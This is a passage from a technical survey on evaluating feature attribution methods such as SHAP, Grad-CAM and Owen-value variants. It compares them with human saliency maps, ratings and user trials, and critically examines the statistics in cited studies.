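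With the smoothed gradient, people recognised 84% of the objects from 5% of the pixels, significantly more than with Bubbles masks. Their pattern of errors was somewhat closer to that for full images, but this difference wasn't significant (*p* = 0.07). The researchers also report that a network's behaviour on its own masked images matched people's significantly better with the best method than with the worst (*p* = 0.009). However, the test statistic they give, 1.888 with 5 degrees of freedom, corresponds to a one-sided *p* of about 0.06.

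### Shapley values and human judgements for text and tables

In *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, Lu and Ma (2024) compared six attribution methods on the language models BERT and RoBERTa, using GPT-4's rankings of words as a stand-in for human ones. They checked GPT-4's rankings against one researcher's on samples of about 80 texts and found correlations of 0.71 to 0.86. Every attribution method agreed only weakly with GPT-4 on the ranking of all the words in a text. But Shapley values and LIME each shared more than 60% of their four most important words with GPT-4, and these two methods were also the most faithful overall. Lu and Ma conclude that an explanation can be both faithful and plausible.

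The 60% overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because the film reviews and voice commands in the test averaged only seven to nine words. Four words picked at random would include, on average, 57% of GPT-4's top four in a seven-word text and 44% in a nine-word text.

For tabular data, *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019) asked people how much each feature contributed to a prediction and compared their answers with SHAP values. In most cases, the model was right and the average correlation was above 0.20. The paper calls this strong agreement, although 0.2 is a low correlation to describe that way.

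### Results for other attribution methods

Most comparisons between network maps and human maps don't involve Shapley values. In 2021, Langlois and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.71 between network maps and the component shared by all six of their human maps. The highest correlation came from applying a form of guided backpropagation to AlexNet, a network from 2012. This method tends to trace edges, which also attract the eye, so the high correlation doesn't prove that AlexNet used the same evidence as people. Christian and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Fel and colleagues in which more accurate networks had maps that were less like human ones.

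Researchers have since extended the comparisons to newer networks. Stefani and colleagues compared attribution maps from three types of network with human gaze on birds, chest X-rays and faces. The results depended on the subject matter as well as the network. Vision Mamba's maps, for example, matched gaze well on X-rays but not on natural images. Each type of network had its own attribution methods, so differences between the maps could come from the networks or from the methods.

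### Four possible cases

An attribution can disagree with a human map because it is wrong about the model, or because the model doesn't use what people use. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, set out the combinations:

| | The attribution is right about the model | The attribution is wrong about the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses what people use | High overlap | Low overlap |
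| The model uses something else | Low overlap | Either |

A high overlap score could come from a faithful map of a model that relies on what people use, or from an unfaithful map that happens to highlight the object. A low score could mean that the map is unfaithful, that the model relies on something else, or both. We can use overlap to test the attribution if other evidence shows that the model relies on what people use, or to test the model if other evidence shows that the attribution is faithful.

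Wang and Wang demonstrated the bottom-left case with an untrained VGG-16 image classifier. They changed each photograph in ways too small for people to see until the network classified it correctly. Its accuracy rose from 0.1% to almost 100%, compared with 72% for a trained VGG-16 on the original photographs. Grad-CAM's maps for the untrained network looked bad and missed the objects. The network was responding to the changes people couldn't see, so anyone judging the maps by appearance would wrongly blame Grad-CAM.

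They also trained a simple linear model to recognise handwritten digits, and used each pixel's weight times its value as a faithful attribution. The model scored 100% in the pointing game. They then changed the weights of the top-left pixel so that it added the same large amount to the score of every digit. The model's accuracy stayed at 79.51%, but its pointing-game score fell to 0%. With marginal Shapley values, the pointing-game score wouldn't change, because the corner pixel has the same value in every image in this data set and its Shapley value would therefore be zero.

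### A classifier that relies on a watermark

A hypothetical dog classifier shows how misleading an overlap score can be. Suppose most of the dog pictures in its training data carried a website's watermark. The classifier gives a picture with both a dog and a watermark a score of 1, of which 0.9 comes from the watermark and 0.1 from the dog. It gives a picture with neither a score of 0. If we divide the first picture into 100 patches, the watermark covers 4, the dog 30 and the background 66. Assuming that the patches within each region contribute equally and that the effects are additive, the Shapley value is 0.225 for each watermark patch, 0.0033 for each dog patch and 0 for each background patch.

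Our rival "explanation" comes from an object detector that marks the dog evenly without using the classifier. The human map is the outline of the dog.

| Test | Shapley values | Object detector |
|---|---|---|
| Top patch is on the dog | No | Yes |
| Share of credit on the dog | 10% | 100% |
| Chance that a dog patch outranks a patch outside the dog | 94% | 100% |
| Fall in the classifier's score after deleting the top four patches | 0.90 | 0.013 |

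The Shapley values describe the classifier exactly but fail the first two tests. The detector passes every overlap test, although its output contains no information about the classifier. A developer who chose between them by overlap would pick the detector and might not discover the problem until the classifier gave a dog without a watermark a score of 0.1.

The third test shows that a rank-based score can hide the classifier's reliance on the watermark even when the attribution is right. The dog patches rank above the 66 background patches and below only the 4 watermark patches, so the faithful map scores 66/70, or 94%. Someone who saw only this score would think that the classifier relied on the dog.

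*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) describes an experiment using images with captions written on them. The researchers had a separate estimate of whether each network relied more on the picture or on the caption. They showed 50 people maps from two gradient-based methods and asked whether the picture or the caption mattered more to the network. People were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

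### Should an explanation look right to people?

Jacovi and Goldberg object to using human judgement to test faithfulness, and their objection also applies to importance maps that people supply in advance. They argue that we need to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes. A human map shows what the model should have used. They are particularly worried about plausible but unfaithful explanations. If a judge reads one next to a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, it may affect a legal decision while misrepresenting how the model reached its prediction.

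In a later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they go further and call the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue, arguing that people who ask for an explanation want to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it was correct. *Sensible AI* (2022) raises the psychological concern that people who have a plausible explanation tend not to look for a more accurate one. For example, a radiologist might glance at a reasonable-looking map and miss that the model relies on a spurious correlation.

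*There is More to Attention* (2025) takes the opposite view, arguing that plausibility should take precedence over other criteria because attribution maps are meant for people. By that standard, we would prefer the object detector to the Shapley values in the watermark example. It is easier to accept the weaker claim that, of two equally faithful explanations, the one people find easier to understand is better. Dembinsky and colleagues similarly treat plausibility as one goal among several because it helps people accept and interpret explanations, but acceptance is only desirable if the explanation is right.

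In Lundberg and Lee's prize-money test, agreement with people was evidence of faithfulness because the participants knew the entire model, which was the rule for how the men earned the money. Young (2019), in *Deep neural network or dermatologist?*, cites the result as further support for using Kernel SHAP on skin-cancer classifiers. But nobody knew whether those networks used the same signs as a dermatologist, so the result isn't evidence that Kernel SHAP is faithful to them.

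Overlap with one human map is a limited measure even of plausibility. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that ambiguous tasks can have several valid explanations, and that what seems plausible depends on a reader's expertise and background. A fair test would need several maps from the people who will use the explanation.

### What human maps are good for

Human maps can help find shortcuts. If a deletion test has shown that an attribution is faithful, the places where it differs from the human map are worth investigating. In the watermark example, a developer who notices the mismatch can cover the corner of the picture and run the classifier again. Wang and Wang describe finding such mismatches as the job of an explanation.

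A mismatch doesn't prove that anything is wrong, though. *GLIMPSE* (2025) describes a vision-language model that correctly answered a question about a sports picture using the court's surface and lines, while people had looked at the players. Court lines are good evidence of which sport is being played. Whether the model should rely on them depends on whether it will also be used on pictures of people playing in a park.

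Human maps can also serve as ground truth for testing attribution methods, provided we have evidence that the model relies on the same parts of a picture that people do. For example, we could replace the background in each picture and check that the output stays the same, then remove the object and check that the output falls. An attribution method that highlighted the background would then be wrong. The evidence can't come from the attribution being tested, since that would be circular.

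To check whether a human map suits a particular model, researchers can treat the map as an attribution and test its faithfulness. *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (2023) found that human maps were less faithful to image classifiers than Grad-CAM was, though maps from people who were explaining a classification were more faithful than maps from people who were making one. By contrast, *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (2023) cites a comparison in which maps from eye movements were more faithful than attribution maps. In one of Lu and Ma's tests, GPT-4 chose words after seeing only a news text and its predicted topic. Removing those words lowered BERT's confidence by 0.58, compared with 0.22 for integrated gradients and 0.89 for Shapley values, so BERT evidently relied to a large extent on words that a reader would also pick.

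### Training models towards human maps

Researchers can also use human maps to change what a model relies on, by adding a training penalty that grows as the model's internal attention departs from the human map. *Learning what and where to attend* (2018) did this with ClickMe, a collection of maps made by clicking. The network classified objects more accurately and attended more to the features people had chosen. In *Gaze-VLM* (2025), a similar penalty based on eye tracking raised the share of the model's ten most attended patches that fell within the human gaze area from 42% to 68%, and performance improved as well.

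Models that agree better with people don't always perform better. Kamp and colleagues trained four language models to attend to the words people had highlighted. On average, this helped in 6 to 8 of 14 tasks, depending on the model, which is about what we would expect if the training made no difference. The clearest improvement was in BERT's recognition of arguments on new topics, where its F1 score rose by 14%. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026) tested whether accuracy depended on agreement by pairing each training example with the eye movements for a different one. Agreement with human gaze fell from 1.04 to 0.01 bits per fixation (people reach 1.97 with each other), but accuracy fell only from 55.9% to 55.8%.

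When this kind of training works, it changes the model, not the explanation method. Suppose we retrain the dog classifier so that 0.9 of its score comes from the dog and 0.1 from the watermark. The dog's share of the Shapley credit rises from 10% to 90%, although we calculate the values as before and they are correct for both classifiers. The object detector scores 100% both times because its output doesn't depend on the classifier.

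We could also raise the overlap by changing the method, for example by multiplying each attribution by the human map. The dog would then get all the credit, even though the classifier still used the watermark. *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* suggests that building human attention into explanations of image classifiers may make the explanations more plausible without making them more faithful. Panda and colleagues' method, FovEx, imitates eye movements across an image and builds its map from blurred spots. It matched human gaze better than competing methods did, but human gaze maps also consist of blurred spots, so part of the gain may come from this similarity in shape. On tests of faithfulness to one image classifier, FovEx beat Grad-CAM at insertion (0.840 against 0.818) but did worse at deletion, where lower is better (0.240 against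 0.157).

Training a model's attention carries a similar risk. The penalty acts on the attention weights, so a network may learn to concentrate them on the dog while information about the watermark still reaches the output by another route. The rise to 68% in *Gaze-VLM* can't rule this out, because it was measured on the attention maps that the training had pushed towards human gaze. Covering the watermark would show which happened in the dog classifier. The score should fall by 0.1 if the training worked, and by 0.9 if only the attention weights changed.

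## Experiments with people who read the explanations

Overlap scores compare an attribution with maps from people who have never seen it. In other experiments, people see the model or its explanation before responding. Researchers may ask them to divide the credit among the features, ask how much they like an explanation, or give them a task and measure whether the explanation helps. These results can differ, because people may like an explanation that doesn't help them, or learn from one they would not have written.

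### Dividing the credit in two small games

Lundberg and Lee ran their tests on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They asked 30 people to divide the sickness score between the two symptoms, and 52 people to divide the prize money among the three men. The answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT.

The paper gives only the most common answer in each group, not how many people gave it. Since there are many ways to split $5, the most common answer among 52 people could come from a minority. The answers fit the Banzhaf value as well as they fit the Shapley value.

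Lundberg and Lee could treat people's answers as the standard because a short story described the entire model. Participants could work out what each of the eight coalitions of men would earn, and it was clear what happened when a man was absent. A photograph cut into 16 regions has 65,536 coalitions, and nobody can tell by looking at it how a network would respond to each one. The viewer would also need to know what replaces a missing region.

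In the prize game, people's answers can also change with the model. If the group earned a dollar for every correct answer instead of for the highest score, the prize would be $9 and the obvious split would be $5, $4 and $0. But someone asked to mark the important parts of a dog photograph will mark the dog, whether the network relies on the dog or on a watermark. The crowd studies therefore provide little evidence about whether people can identify the regions a network uses.

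### Rating explanations of images

The largest collection of ratings is PASTA (Perceptual Assessment System for explanaTion of Artificial intelligence), from Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*. It covers seven classifiers, 20 explanation methods and 1,000 images of indoor scenes, everyday objects and animals, and monuments. For each image, the researchers computed 46 explanations by combining methods with classifiers, and had people rate about 21 of them. Five people scored each one from 1 to 5 on six questions.

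The results reflect the preferences of 24 raters, who all lived in India, were between 19 and 37 years old, and already had training in deep learning and explanation methods. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* reports 633,000 ratings in total, which would require each person to rate about 4,400 explanations. Its appendix instead gives 147 explanations per person, enough for only about 21,000 ratings.

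The first question asked whether the explanation was "consistent with how I would explain the predicted class". The average over all methods was 2.83. Some of the scores were:

| Method | ResNet50 | ViT-B | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 3.00 | 3.10 | 3.14 |
| LIME | 2.51 | 3.00 | 2.75 |
| Grad-CAM | 3.22 | 2.63 | 2.40 |
| EigenCAM | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.27 |
| FullGrad | 3.50 | 2.28 | Not tested |

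SHAP scored slightly above average for all three classifiers, while the scores for Grad-CAM and FullGrad depended heavily on the classifier. SHAP also scored slightly above average when it attributed predictions to named concepts, such as "beak" or "wheel", instead of image regions (3.08 and 3.09 for two classifiers). Kazmierczak and colleagues conclude that people tend to prefer methods like LIME and SHAP, which test how the model's output changes when the input changes. The average scores support this only weakly, since LIME was below average for two of the three classifiers.

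EigenCAM scored higher than SHAP for every classifier, although its map doesn't depend on the class the model chose. The map shows the strongest pattern of activity in one of the network's last layers, so it would stay the same even if the network's final step turned that activity into a different answer. Such a map can look right because it covers the main object, but it doesn't show why the network answered "dog" instead of "cat".

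The second question was whether the explanation could be trusted, and its average score was 2.82, almost the same as for the first. The raters had no way to check what the model was doing, so they probably trusted the explanations that matched their own. A rating study can measure how clear or convincing people find an explanation, but not whether it is true of the model.

Kazmierczak and colleagues also compared the ratings with four versions of a faithfulness measure, which differ in what replaces the hidden parts of the image. They found no correlation stronger than 0.11 and concluded that ratings and faithfulness capture different aspects of an explanation. That is probably right, but this measure is a weak test of it because it gave the methods such similar scores. In the version with the most sophisticated way of filling the hidden parts, the average scores ranged only from 0.11 to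 0.15 for ResNet50, and every method scored 0.02 for ViT-B and CLIP.

Kazmierczak and colleagues also trained a network to predict the ratings and used it to modify RISE. RISE normally gives a random mask more weight if the classifier still gives the right class a high score when it sees only the unmasked parts of the picture. The modified version gave more weight to masks that people were likely to approve of. For a picture of an interior, the predicted rating rose from 4.13 to 4.32, but a faithfulness score fell from 0.098 to 0.033. The map began to "hallucinate zones of interest" and leave out others. For a picture of a Renaissance building, the predicted rating rose from 2.82 to 3.15 and faithfulness barely changed. These are only two examples, but the first shows that an explanation can become more appealing and less accurate at the same time.

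Using predicted ratings to choose among existing explanations was safer, since every candidate had at least been computed from the classifier. When the researchers picked the explanation with the highest predicted rating for each image, average faithfulness was 0.063, compared with 0.058 across all the methods.

### How the display changes the judgement

The same attribution can look very different depending on the colour scale chosen to draw it. In the example of the dog with the watermark, each watermark patch has a Shapley value of 0.225 and each dog patch has a value of 0.0033. If the colour scale runs from 0 to 0.225, the dog is almost invisible. If every value of 0.0033 or more gets the brightest colour, the dog and the watermark look equally important.

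*Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) tested the effect of such choices with 90 people. The researchers drew Grad-CAM maps as solid masks, contour lines or heatmaps, and showed each type to 30 people. In each of 60 trials, a participant saw nine versions of one map, drawn with different settings, and selected those that captured the object well.

The type of display made no significant difference on its own, but as the map fitted the object better, the number of versions people accepted rose almost twice as steeply for contours and heatmaps as for masks. People accepted 3.6 of the nine versions on average when the map spilled over the edges of the object, and 2.4 when it covered only part of it. A broad, blurred map may therefore get better ratings than a precise one, even if the network relies only on the dog's ears.

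*Visual explanations for polyp detection* (Hicks, Storås and colleagues, 2022) compared Grad-CAM with SHAP, though the effects of the display are hard to separate from those of the method. The participants, 54 medical professionals from eight countries, saw ten images of the bowel with a network's verdict on whether each contained a polyp. For each verdict, they chose the more helpful of two explanations, one from Grad-CAM and one from SHAP. Afterwards, 30 said that Grad-CAM would be useful in clinical practice, 3 chose SHAP and 14 chose both. But they hardly agreed on which explanation was better in individual cases (kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.05).

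Grad-CAM appeared as a smooth heatmap with red for the most important areas. SHAP appeared as coloured blocks, with one colour for evidence in favour of the prediction and another for evidence against it. Participants complained about the colours and the number of blocks, and one wanted red for disease and green for healthy tissue, which is not what the colours meant. The result might have been different if the researchers had drawn both attributions in the same style. Hicks and colleagues suggest that the preference may be superficial.

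Some doctors liked Grad-CAM because its red area was usually on the polyp. But some images in the collection have a green box in one corner that shows the position of the endoscope, and a network could learn to rely on that box, as the dog classifier relied on the watermark. A map that showed the polyp in red would then be wrong about what the network used.

### Learning to predict the model

A task can provide stronger evidence than a rating because its answers can be right or wrong. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), Colin, Fel and colleagues tested whether attribution maps help people learn what a classifier will do. They recruited 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk and analysed responses from 723, about 240 for each of three classifiers.

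In each of three rounds, participants saw five training images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. Some people saw an attribution map with each training image, but nobody saw maps with the new images, where they could have revealed the classifier's answer without explaining it.

The researchers compared six attribution methods with two other conditions. One group saw no maps, and another saw maps of visually striking areas, calculated without using the classifier. The second group shows whether any extra picture helps, perhaps by making people pay more attention. Averaged over the three rounds, the share of correct predictions was:

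| What people saw during training | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Plain gradient | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| Integrated gradients | 71% | 83% | 59% |
| Smoothed gradient | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

The husky classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. It was wrong on half of the examples, so people couldn't succeed just by naming the animal. Grad-CAM helped most, raising accuracy by 21 percentage points. For the leaves, the gain was at most 10 points, and no method helped significantly with the foxes. Colin and colleagues report that the eight conditions explained 8.9% of the variation in scores for the huskies and wolves (a medium effect) and 4.2% for the leaves (a small one).

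Colin and colleagues then compared each method's usefulness with its faithfulness, as measured by a deletion test. More faithful methods weren't more useful. If anything, they were slightly less useful, and some of the least useful methods for the first two classifiers had among the best deletion scores. This is a good reason not to substitute deletion scores for experiments with people. Faithfulness may still matter, because the comparison included only six methods for each classifier, and deletion scores depend on how the test replaces the missing pixels. A coarse map can also be enough for a user who only needs to learn that the classifier relies on the background.

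Colin and colleagues suspect that the fox maps showed people where to look but not which feature mattered there. If the map highlights the ears of both animals, a participant still doesn't know whether the classifier responds to their shape, size or colour. In line with this, the maps were less useful when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more alike. Colin and colleagues didn't test a Shapley method, but Shapley values for image regions have the same limitation, because they give each region only a number.

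There is some evidence that Shapley values can help people predict a model's output. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* cites a 2014 experiment in which Štrumbelj and Kononenko found a significant improvement in people's predictions.

Other researchers have asked people to recognise a picture from the parts that an explanation selects. *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* describes an experiment by Zhang and others (2019), who divided photographs of scenes into 50 segments and revealed them in order of importance. People needed fewer segments to recognise the scene when SHAP had ranked them than when other people had ranked them. The human rankings put the main object first, while those from SHAP included more of its surroundings, which help people recognise a scene. The experiment shows that the segments SHAP ranked highest were informative to people,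 but it doesn't test whether they mattered most to the network.

*Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* found that the best method depended on the type of picture. People could easily classify indoor scenes and landscapes from the areas that Grad-CAM selected, but not single objects. The reverse was true for XRAI, which highlights whole regions. When a network classified the same fragments, largely the same Grad-CAM and XRAI selections were easy for it as for people, but this was not the case for selections based on human eye movements or drawings.

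### Checking a model's alerts

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* tested SHAP on a task closer to everyday work. In banks and hospitals, models raise alerts and a person decides whether each one is correct. The two experiments had 159 participants in total, most of them students.

In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged whether a model had correctly classified people as earning more than $50,000 a year. They saw each of ten cases twice, first with the person's details and the model's confidence, and then with SHAP values added. Their accuracy was 59% without SHAP and 61% with it, not a significant difference (*p* = 0.35). A separate test ruled out a difference of more than five percentage points. The small gain could also have come from seeing the case a second time. SHAP made no meaningful difference to how much mental effort the students reported.

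The second experiment used predictions of whether pupils would pass mathematics, with 13 features instead of five. The 57 participants, mainly graduate students, were split into two groups. Each group saw SHAP values for a different half of the cases, so nobody had to judge a case twice. Again, there was no significant gain in accuracy. The estimated odds of a correct answer were about 1.13 times as high with SHAP values, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.49 to 2.6, which doesn't rule out a substantial benefit or harm.

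The explanations did influence people's reasoning. In one case, SHAP gave a large value to the pupil's absences. Eleven of the 29 people who saw this value mentioned the absences when explaining their answer, compared with 2 of the 20 who didn't see it. In the first experiment, students wrote that they took an intuitive explanation as evidence that the prediction was correct and adjusted the model's confidence when an explanation seemed odd.

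An intuitive explanation is weak evidence that a prediction is correct. A prediction can be wrong even when the reasons for it are sensible. For example, a model may predict that a pupil will fail because she has many absences, when she has studied at home and passes. SHAP can correctly attribute this prediction to the absences without showing that it is wrong. The explanation helps people check the prediction only if it exposes a mistake they can recognise from their own knowledge. The results are therefore evidence against the usefulness of SHAP for this task, at least when students do the checking, but not against its faithfulness.

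### Trials with professionals

Only about 5% of evaluations of AI explanations are trials in which real users do their own work, according to Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*. In their own trial, eight sleep medicine professionals searched overnight recordings for arousals, brief interruptions of sleep that help doctors diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea. Each participant worked through about twelve hours of recordings.

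The professionals worked without help, with an AI system that only marked suspected arousals, or with a transparent version that also showed confidence scores and the signals that contributed most to each detection. The attributions came from DeepLIFT, the method Deep SHAP builds on, so the trial didn't test Shapley values directly. In some sessions participants started from the AI's suggestions, and in others they used the suggestions to review their own scoring.

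The benefit was clearest when the professionals used the system for review. Their median performance in identifying individual arousals was about 30% better with the transparent version than with the one that only marked suspected arousals. Review and transparency both slowed the work, and most participants preferred help from the start. Seven of the eight said they would adopt the system with few or no changes.

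This is more relevant to clinical practice than a test with students, but eight people are too few for a precise estimate. The trial also can't separate the effect of the attributions from that of the confidence scores. The AI alone did better than unaided experts when Kraft and colleagues judged both by the clinical standard used to train the AI. By that standard, experts could improve by accepting more of its suggestions without understanding them.

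Kraft and colleagues cite other studies in which explanations changed how clinicians responded to advice. In a 2024 experiment by Prinster and others, radiologists were more accurate and more receptive to an AI's advice when it pointed to features of the image than when it compared the image with typical examples, though the radiologists were largely unaware of this influence. Being more receptive helps when the advice is right but does harm when it is wrong, so a trial needs to report results for right and wrong advice separately.

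To isolate the effect of the attributions, researchers could show every participant the same predictions and confidence scores, but give one group real attribution maps and another group convincing maps that don't depend on the model. If both groups did equally well, the benefit would have come from having a map to look at rather than from information about the model.

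## Attributing to image regions that people recognise

The doctors who compared explanations of polyp images disliked the coloured blocks in SHAP's maps. Several research groups have tried to replace such blocks with regions that follow the contents of the picture. The regions are the players in the game, so redrawing them can change how much credit each part of the picture gets, as well as how the map looks.

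### Why single pixels make poor players

If each pixel is a player, a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, has 50,176 players and 2⁵⁰¹⁷⁶ coalitions. Sampling avoids evaluating every coalition, but a random half of the pixels looks like static, which few networks have learned to handle. A single pixel also rarely matters while its neighbours are visible, so the credit is split into thousands of tiny values. Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026), in *MorphoSHAP*, add that a pixel has little meaning in isolation.

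Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, also blame the dummy axiom, which they think wrongly gives zero to pixels whose neighbours can substitute for them. But the axiom applies only to pixels that add nothing to any coalition, including those without their neighbours. If every pixel in a region were like that, adding them one by one would never change the output, so the whole region would be irrelevant too. The dummy axiom is therefore not a good reason to group pixels, though there are good practical reasons to do so.

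### How grouping changes the credit

Suppose a dog classifier gives a score of 1 if the nose and at least one ear are visible, and 0 otherwise. This is the glove game again, with the nose as the left glove. A second classifier gives a score of 1 only if the nose and both ears are visible.

| What the classifier needs | Nose | Each ear | Both ears, added up | Both ears as one player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
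| The nose and at least one ear | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| The nose and both ears | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Grouping the ears raises their credit when the classifier needs only one of them, and lowers it when the classifier needs both. The two classifiers now get the same explanation despite this difference.

*Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) traces the gap to interactions among three or more features. If only two features interact and they belong to different groups, each side gets half of the joint effect, whether the players are single features or groups. But when the nose and both ears produce a joint effect, the ears get two thirds of it as separate players and half as a group.

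In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) use the conditional value function and prove that a group's Shapley value equals the sum of its features' Shapley values if the groups are independent and the model is a sum of functions, one for each group. An image classifier that combines evidence from different regions doesn't satisfy the second condition. They also calculate that putting 50 features into five groups reduces the exact computation by a factor of more than 10¹³, but warn that grouping can hide what single features contribute.

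### The Owen value

These methods divide a group's credit among its members using the Owen value, which Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977. The players still arrive in random order, but members of the same group must arrive consecutively. This leaves far fewer coalitions to test. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of six players in the groups {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5} and {6}, where player 1 can join only 8 coalitions of the others instead of 32.

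If we group the ears, the nose must come first or last, so it gets 1/2 and each ear gets 1/4. The members' credits always add up to what the group would get as one player.

The result depends on where we draw the lines. According to *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (2025), the value's axioms include symmetry within groups and symmetry between groups. They don't require equal credit for two interchangeable features in different groups. Suppose we group the nose with the left ear and leave the right ear by itself. For the first classifier, the four possible orders are:

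| Order of arrival | Nose adds | Left ear adds | Right ear adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nose, left ear, right ear | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Left ear, nose, right ear | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right ear, nose, left ear | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right ear, left ear, nose | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **3/4** | **1/4** | **0** |

The right ear gets nothing, although the classifier treats both ears alike. A straight cut through a photograph can easily produce such a grouping.

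### SHAP's rectangles

SHAP's partition method applies the Owen value to groups within groups. (SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* notes that these nested values are sometimes called Winter values.) For an image, it works as follows:

1. Cut the picture in half across its longer side.
2. For each half, measure how much it changes the output when the other half is hidden and when it is visible, and average the two.
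3. Cut the rectangles with the most credit in half again, and repeat.
4. When the budget of model runs is used up, divide each remaining rectangle's credit equally among its pixels.

Rashid and colleagues write the second step as a formula. Let *T*₁ and *T*₂ be the halves of a region *T*, and *Q* the part of the picture outside *T* that is visible. The credit of a pixel *i* in *T*₁ is

$$\Omega_i(Q,T)=\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,T_1)+\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q\cup T_2,\,T_1)$$

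According to SHAP's documentation, the running time of the full calculation is proportional to the square of the number of features. That is far better than exponential, but the square of 50,176 pixels is about 2.5 billion, so in practice the method stops early and leaves blocks of pixels undivided. It can also miss effects that cancel out. If one half of a rectangle raises the score by 0.4 and the other lowers it by 0.4, the rectangle's total is zero, which gives the method no basis for dividing it.

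Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2021), in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, save more time by cutting images into quarters and discarding any quarter without positive credit. They prove that this gives exact Shapley values if an image counts as positive whenever any part of it does, as when a blood smear contains one infected cell. The dog classifier does not meet this condition, because it needs both the nose and the ears to give a positive score. Once a cut separates them, the search finds nothing.

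### ShapBPT: regions that follow colour

ShapBPT keeps the calculation and replaces the rectangles. It starts with every pixel as its own region and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest

$$\text{colour range}^2\times\text{area}\times\sqrt{\text{perimeter}}$$

measured on the merged region. Small, compact areas of even colour therefore merge first. After 50,175 merges, a single region covers the whole picture. The record of the merges is a binary partition tree, which the method then follows from the top down, splitting regions where SHAP would cut rectangles. The classifier has no influence on the tree, but it does determine which branches the method explores.

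Rashid and colleagues expect pixels of similar colour in a coherent shape to have similar Shapley values. If so, a few splits along the edges of an object can replace many straight cuts. They compared ShapBPT with SHAP's rectangles in seven experiments on photographs, faces and defective hazelnuts, with several kinds of model. ShapBPT generally did better on deletion, insertion and overlap with outlines of the objects or defects. With ResNet50 on 574 ImageNet photographs, however, SHAP's rectangles did slightly better on insertion and worse on deletion.

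The outline scores are harder to interpret, because a network may recognise an object from only part of it. Rashid and colleagues reply that this shouldn't bias the comparison, since every method faces the same conditions. But the same conditions can favour a method that tends to fill in whole objects. They also tested an artificial model whose output is the fraction of the object's pixels that are visible, so that the outline is the right answer. They call this test fully unbiased, but for a linear model like this one, the Owen values equal the ordinary Shapley values however the pixels are grouped. The test therefore measures which method finds an outline sooner, and ShapBPT's regions are designed to follow outlines. It doesn't show how well the method works on a model that relies on something else.

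Twenty graduate students also ranked four maps for each of four pictures (a butterfly, a ladybird, a street sign and a bench) by how much they helped in understanding the prediction:

| Method | Ranked first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 |
| SHAP's rectangles | 6% | 3.24 |

ShapBPT's lead over the rectangles was significant at the 0.05 level (*p* = 0.00008), but its leads over Grad-CAM (*p* = 0.079) and LIME (*p* = 0.092) were not. The students said they liked its crisp, clean maps, but like the PASTA raters, they couldn't check the maps against the network. Rashid and colleagues describe the study as small and preliminary.

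### MorphoSHAP: shapes with names

MorphoSHAP builds its players from differences in brightness. For each brightness level, it finds the connected areas darker than that level and those at least as bright, then fills any holes in them. Any two of the resulting shapes are either separate or nested. To limit the number of players, it drops shapes that overlap too much with ones already kept. It then assigns each remaining shape to one of eight size classes and gives it a label such as "circle", "rectangle" or "elongated". It estimates ordinary Shapley values for the shapes with Kernel SHAP, using 1,024 coalitions and filling hidden shapes with grey.

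The labels make it possible to explain a prediction in a few words, for example that a large elongated structure and a small circular one mainly support it. They also let an analyst compare images, which is hard with superpixels because those in one image don't correspond to those in another. The labels aren't always right. In a test on traffic signs, the method found and correctly named the sign's shape 74% of the time.

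Prabhakaran and colleagues compared MorphoSHAP with ten other methods. For ResNet-50, the scores included:

| Method | Photographs: deletion | Photographs: insertion | Satellite images: deletion | Satellite images: insertion | Galaxies: deletion | Galaxies: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP's rectangles | 0.301 | 0.869 | 0.346 | 0.661 | 0.095 | 0.796 |
| ShapBPT | 0.182 | 0.802 | 0.273 | 0.530 | 0.091 | 0.760 |
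| MorphoSHAP | 0.131 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.864 | 0.137 | 0.851 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.260 | 0.705 | 0.354 | 0.552 | 0.147 | 0.668 |

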